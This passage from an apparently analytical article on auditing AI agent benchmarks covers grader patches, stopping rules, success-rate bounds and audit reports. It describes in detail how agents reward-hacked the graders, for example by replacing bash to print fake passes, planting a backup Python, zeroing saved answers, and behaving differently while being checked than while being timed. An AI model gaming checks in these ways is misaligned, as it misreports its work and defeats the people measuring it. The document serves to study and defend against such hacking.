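Terminal-Bench's patch was clever but failed. The original grader read the test results from the agent's terminal, where the agent could print anything. The patched grader ran the tests separately and put a secret random marker before and after the results, so that it could ignore text printed elsewhere. The agent got around this without guessing the marker. It replaced `bash`, the program that starts the tests, with its own version, which printed a false pass between the two markers when the grader called it.

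The designers could check `bash` before using it, but the checking program would also be in the agent's container, where an agent with administrator rights could replace it too. FrontierSWE's patch searched several locations for an untouched copy of Python, and one of the copies it accepted was a backup that the agent had put there.

The FrontierSWE result may overstate the problem. BenchJack couldn't download the benchmark's real containers, so it used simple stand-ins. On several tasks, missing files made the test script crash before the new defences started, which helped the exploit. But the backup-copy trick works even when the defences start, so the patch would probably have failed anyway.

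Wang and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of whether a patch holds is whether the grader's data come from a different user, process or container than the agent's. The argument is persuasive, but the evidence is less clear-cut than they suggest. They drew the conclusion after seeing the results, which covered only ten benchmarks, and they cite OSWorld and AgentBench as examples on both sides. MLE-bench keeps its private answers and grading away from the agent, yet the exploit worked on 74 competitions because the same answers were public.

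Separation stops an agent from tampering with the grader, but it can't fix a leaked answer or a check that accepts wrong solutions. Without separation, patches for those faults may not matter, because the agent can ignore the test and change the result.

Sometimes even a separate grader wouldn't be enough. Zhong and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent must destroy a file with `shred`, which overwrites the data several times before deleting it. An agent can delete the file without overwriting it. Either way, the file is missing from the container, and the grader can't examine the underlying disk to see whether the data are still there.

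A check that searches the agent's command history for `shred` would reject an honest agent that overwrote the file with its own program, and would accept a dishonest one that used `shred` on a different file. The designers would do better to give the task a small virtual disk that the grader can read afterwards, or to drop the task.

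## Deciding when to stop and what an audited benchmark can claim

Every patch is new code that an attacker can try to get around, so an audit has no natural end. Designers can stop when the budget runs out, when their current attacker finds nothing new, or when a separate and stronger attacker fails.

A fixed budget is easy to plan, but reaching it is no evidence that the grader is sound. Zhong and colleagues stopped their main KernelBench run after about 24 hours, while its attacker was still finding exploits. Stopping when the attacker fails ties the decision to a result, although a weak attacker may fail while many shortcuts remain. Failure by a stronger attacker that took no part in the patching is better evidence. But if that attacker finds an exploit and the designers patch it, they need new attempts, preferably by another model, for the final check.

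### KernelBench round by round

Zhong and colleagues tested the matrix-multiplication grader as it stood after several rounds of that run. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Grader | Gemini 3.1 Pro: unhinted | Gemini 3.1 Pro: hinted | Opus 4.7: unhinted | Opus 4.7: hinted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 62% | 61% | 44% |
| After round 2 | 2% | 17% | 2% | 11% |
| After round 5 | 61% | 41% | 2% | 15% |
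| After rounds 8, 11 and 13 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After round 2, only one of Gemini's 49 unhinted attacks succeeded, and a designer could easily have decided the work was done. After round 5, 30 of them succeeded. The team scored the same 49 submissions both times, so the increase came from changes to the grader. The paper doesn't explain why, but a later patch may have replaced an earlier defence, as happened to the correct repair in round 11.

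The 61% comes from a version of the grader in which the team had relaxed two over-strict defences. Before that change, the round-5 grader blocked all of Gemini's unhinted attacks but also rejected every honest solution. The over-strict defences hid the weakness, so a designer who looked only at those attacks would have had no warning of it. A stopping rule therefore has to include the honest pass rate.

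It should also include more than one attacker. Opus's unhinted success rate was 2% after both rounds, so a designer who tested only with Opus would have missed the relapse.

The loop's own attacker gave up sooner when it couldn't read the grader. In that case, it gave up at round 2 if the tasks didn't share patches and at round 5 if they did. When it could read the grader, it gave up at round 8 without shared patches. With shared patches, it was still finding exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. The stop at round 2 was also the least reliable, since the patches from that run had no effect on Opus.

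By round 8 of the main run, all the attacks by the two stronger models failed, so a designer relying on those attacks could have stopped there. The later rounds may still have been worthwhile, because the attacker was finding exploits that weren't on the public list, and a future model might find them too. The saved attacks can't show whether the later rounds helped, because their success rate was already zero.

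### What a string of failures proves

Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability *p* in each independent attempt. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If all *n* fail, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 49 | 5.9% |
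| 133 | 2.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Gemini's 49 unhinted attacks on the final KernelBench grader all failed, but its true success rate could still be about 5.9%. That rate may be acceptable for a leaderboard. But in training, a model that attempted the task 100 times at that rate would earn false credit about six times, and the reward would reinforce the exploit.

All 133 of Gemini's hinted attacks failed too, but the bound of 2.2% is too low because the attempts weren't independent. They reused 15 published strategies about nine times each, and a grader that blocks a strategy once will probably block it again. If every attempt at a strategy had the same outcome, there would be only 15 independent results, which raises the bound to 18%. Even that bound is valid only if the strategies are a random sample of possible exploits, and published strategies aren't.

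The loops built by Zhong and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues can both declare a task robust after three failed attempts. That is a poor basis for the claim, because three failures only bound the attacker's success rate at 63%. Each further round also makes a false declaration more likely, since the attacker gets another chance to fail. If an attacker succeeds in 30% of its attempts and the fixer's patches do nothing, the attacker will fail three times in a row in about 34% of rounds. Over ten rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is 98.5%, so the loop would almost certainly declare the task robust with the shortcut still there.

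Zeng and colleagues add two conditions that help a little. The loop can label a task robust only if it has accepted at least one effective patch and no attack on the current version has earned the target credit. This prevents a few failed attacks from overriding an earlier success against the same grader. But each accepted patch creates a new version, so earlier successes stop counting even if the patch is poor. Designers can avoid this problem by choosing a number of fresh attempts in advance and running them after the loop stops.

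Even many failed attacks don't prove that a grader is correct. Rajan had a coding agent attack Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific tasks, for up to an hour per task. It earned no credit on any of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan also took correct outputs for 40 tasks, corrupted them in known ways, such as scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows, and submitted them. Five graders accepted outputs that should have failed. One gave full credit for tables in which every location was "not a number". The agent had attacked the tasks for four of these five graders without success.

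### Preparing a grader for stronger models

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their loop can patch only the exploits its attacker finds. They consider this less serious when the attacker and the tested agent belong to the same generation, because both will probably find the same exploits. They suggest updating the attacker periodically to deal with later models.

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues, a team that includes all six of them, tested whether a weak model can prepare a benchmark for stronger ones if it gets more computing. Their system works as follows:

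1. **Separate the grader.** The system runs the reference solution in a throwaway container and notes which files change. It uses this to list the files that it will copy from the agent's container to a clean one, where the grader runs.
2. **Attack.** A grader-aware attacker makes up to three attempts in each round, for at most 15 rounds.
3. **Patch.** The fixer can change the grader, the agent's environment or the list of files.
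4. **Validate.** A reviewing model looks for weakened tests, every usable saved honest solution must still pass, and a new solver that can't see the grader must complete the task.

The new solver catches faults that saved solutions miss. In one image-classification task, a patch accepted all 11 saved solutions but rejected a new honest one because it needed a file the patch had removed from the list. The fixer restored the file and kept the defence.

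GPT-5.6 Luna did all the attacking and patching on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks and 155 SETA tasks, and GPT-5.6 Terra did it on 53 KernelBench tasks. Three stronger models then made three attempts per task in each condition. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on the original benchmark, after separation alone, and after the full process.

| Benchmark | Attacker | Blind attacks | Grader-aware attacks | Honest attempts |
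|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5 → 19.9 → 7.8 | 82.4 → 89.9 → 49.3 | 90.5 → 91.2 → 92.5 |
| Terminal-Bench | Opus 5 | 69.9 → 30.1 → 12.1 | 99.3 → 96.1 → 63.1 | 93.1 → 94.4 → 91.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 → 19.9 → 8.2 | 83.3 → 78.4 → 40.2 | 80.7 → 81.4 → 79.1 |
| SETA | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.0 → 46.9 → 20.2 | 80.6 → 86.5 → 66.2 | 94.2 → 91.2 → 90.3 |
| SETA | Opus 5 | 90.1 → 62.8 → 35.1 | 98.9 → 95.1 → 74.2 | 95.3 → 96.3 → 90.3 |
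| SETA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2 → 63.2 → 27.5 | 92.9 → 86.7 → 71.8 | 92.5 → 92.5 → 84.5 |
| KernelBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 95.6 → 96.9 → 62.9 | 95.6 → 98.7 → 96.9 |
| KernelBench | Opus 5 | 93.1 → 3.1 → 0.0 | 98.1 → 92.5 → 81.1 | 98.7 → 100.0 → 98.1 |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9 → 1.3 → 1.9 | 64.2 → 74.2 → 44.0 | 92.5 → 92.5 → 90.6 |

Blind attacks became much less successful on every benchmark. The patches made after separation also lowered the success of grader-aware attacks by 33 to 41 points on Terminal-Bench and by 15 to 21 points on SETA, depending on the attacker. Sol is the only attacker from the same company as Luna and Terra, so this is good evidence that a weak model's defences can also stop exploits by models outside its own family.

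Attackers that could read the grader still succeeded in 40–81% of attempts. With three attempts per task, Opus 5 hacked 71.6% of the patched Terminal-Bench tasks and 88.7% of the patched KernelBench tasks at least once. The blind rates are a better guide to current scores, but the graders of open benchmarks may end up in training data, and a stronger agent may guess what they check.

Separation was the most important defence against published exploits. Given descriptions of eight of them, Opus 5 had a 95.4% success rate on Terminal-Bench. Separation reduced this to 18.3%, and the full process reduced it to 5.2%. Running the loop without separation reduced it only to 82.0%.

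The honest pass rates changed by about two points or less on Terminal-Bench and KernelBench. On SETA they fell by 4 to 8 points, so the team's claim that the process largely preserves honest work is slightly overstated for that benchmark.

#### When would more rounds help?

On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5's success rate with grader-aware attacks fell from 96.1% after separation to 76.8% after two rounds, 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after 15, when it was still falling. Against blind attacks, almost all the loop's improvement came in the first five rounds. These are averages over 102 tasks, so a relapse on a single task, like the one in KernelBench, might not show up in them.

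Cost is a weak reason to stop early. Zeng and colleagues estimate model fees of $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench and $4.42 on KernelBench, excluding some judging and reviewing. They also tried collecting up to 15 exploits per task and patching them all at once, which cost $0.24 per task. With validation, this method left Opus 5's grader-aware success at 83.3%. The full loop did much better, but part of its advantage may come from extra compute rather than from attacking each new patch.

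One KernelBench task, which involves writing a faster program to average numbers, shows that a task classified as robust can still be exploitable. The attacker first overwrote the saved correct answers with zeros and returned zeros itself. Several patches later, it returned correct results while the grader was checking them and zeros while it was measuring speed. When the fixer closed that gap, the attacker calculated the answer once and reused it, because every timed run had the same input. The fixer then changed the inputs, and after the next three attacks failed, the loop classified the task as robust. In a separate test, Opus found another exploit by doing the calculation on the main processor, which the timer did not measure, and giving the graphics processor only trivial work.

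Zeng and colleagues describe "robust" as an outcome for one attacker and one search budget, not a guarantee. The approach may work less well on tasks that Luna can't solve, because Luna then can't check whether an honest solution still passes. Those tasks matter most for testing the strongest models. Another weakness is that Sol judged which attacks, including its own, counted as hacks.

### Secrecy or outside audits

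Readers usually have to trust a benchmark's auditors, especially if the benchmark is private. Spence and colleagues don't release SRE-Bench's binaries or tasks. Researchers can ask the team to evaluate a model or agent, and the team runs the test and reports the results.

The case for keeping programs secret is strong in reverse engineering, where recognising a program can replace much of the analysis. Secrecy also protects more than 5,000 hours of expert work on 19 programs, an average of over 260 hours each, because publishing a program is irreversible.

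The drawback is that outsiders can't search the binaries for leaked names, read the graders or examine successful runs. They could ask the team to test an agent told to look for shortcuts, but the service reports only metrics, and a high score wouldn't show whether the agent had cheated. An independent check would be especially useful because employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models lead the results, and of Vals AI, which publishes a leaderboard, co-wrote the paper. Readers can't rule out bias, though these affiliations aren't evidence of it.

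A secret benchmark can also leak during testing, because an agent that runs through a company's servers sends the company whatever it reads from the binary. The benchmark stays private only if the company keeps that material out of its training data.

Terminal-Bench took the opposite approach and benefited from it. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the benchmark's issue trackers held more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks within months of version 2.0's release. Outside audits and reports had already identified half of the 28 tasks that eventually needed repair. Similarly, Rajan sent DeepSWE's maintainers a tested repair for each of its nine hackable tasks, which nobody outside the SRE-Bench team could do for SRE-Bench.

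Releasing a benchmark openly lets models train on its tasks and solutions, and lets any attacker learn how the grader works. Those risks seem acceptable for a benchmark whose maintainers can easily replace its tasks, but less so for SRE-Bench. Its designers could instead give a few outside auditors access under a confidentiality agreement and publish each program when they retire it. They could also publish a hash of every binary now, so that anyone could later confirm that a released program was the one used to produce the reported scores.

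### Checks after release

Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human reviews, model-assisted audits and exploit tests before release, but nearly a third of its tasks still needed repair. Most of the faults that Buchanan and colleagues describe blocked honest solutions. In 57% of the repaired tasks, the instructions didn't match the grader. In one database task, for example, the agent had to leave a file unchanged byte for byte, but this requirement was missing from the instructions. In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. A task could have both faults.

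A task can therefore break even if nobody has changed it, so designers should rerun the reference solutions regularly. Models can help find other faults, but people still have to review the results. The team's automated audit missed 29% of the tasks that were eventually repaired, and 43% of the tasks it flagged were not among those repaired. Its true error rates are probably higher, because the audit helped choose which tasks to repair.

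Maintainers also have to check the scores that developers submit. The Terminal-Bench team did this in its leaderboard integrity update of April 2026, which penalised both cheating and reward hacking. Zhong and colleagues criticise such responses as manual and reactive. That criticism is fair, but these responses are still needed when developers cheat.

Published run records let outsiders make these checks. Rajan replayed the recorded actions of eight Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard entries on 22 tasks, chosen mostly because their tests check few of the requirements. Of the 142 runs that passed again, a model judged four to be wrong, and version 2.1 had fixed none of the faults that let them pass. Rajan also attacked SWE-Bench Pro V2 after engineers had spent 404 hours repairing it and found 23 of 100 sampled tasks hackable.

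A benchmark needs a new audit for each new generation of models. Luo and colleagues confirmed reward hacking by GPT-5.5 on 1.3% of matched Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks and by GPT-5.6 Sol on 12.8%. They didn't standardise the set-ups, so the increase may not be entirely due to the models. But an auditor who had tested only with GPT-5.5 would have had little reason to expect it.

After a repair, Luo and colleagues replay the old exploit, run new attempts, and judge any passes by the original standard. The new attempts are needed because one of their patches blocked the recorded exploit but left the same answer reachable by another route. If no agent passes honestly after a repair, they report that the shortcut is closed but don't approve the task for reuse. They tested this procedure on only three cases, but it would be good for any audit report to distinguish between closing a shortcut and approving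 a task for reuse.

### What an audit report should state

The examples in this table come from the Terminal-Bench experiment by Zeng and colleagues.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Models, versions and instructions | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to pass without doing the work |
| Access | What each attacker could see | Nothing extra, published exploits, or the grader's code |
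| Attempts | Number per task, and whether they were independent | Three per task in each condition, with no record of earlier attempts |
| Shortcuts found | Number of each type and the tasks affected | Descriptions for selected tasks |
| Fixes | What changed, and which checks prevent a return | A separate container for the grader and up to 15 rounds of patches |
| Honest pass rate | Before and after, for each model | 93.1% before and 91.2% after for Opus 5 |
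| Remaining attack success | Share of attempts and of tasks, with an upper bound if it is zero | Opus 5 succeeded in 12.1% of blind and 63.1% of grader-aware attempts |

The report also needs a date and a version number, because a new model or a change to the benchmark can make the results obsolete. Designers can publish all of these items without revealing a solution, even if the benchmark is private.

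Designers who publish such a report can state how often particular attackers succeeded under particular conditions, but they can't claim that the benchmark has no shortcuts. For KernelBench, an accurate claim would be that two models attacked one task 98 times without hints and failed every time, after a correction that let honest solutions pass again.
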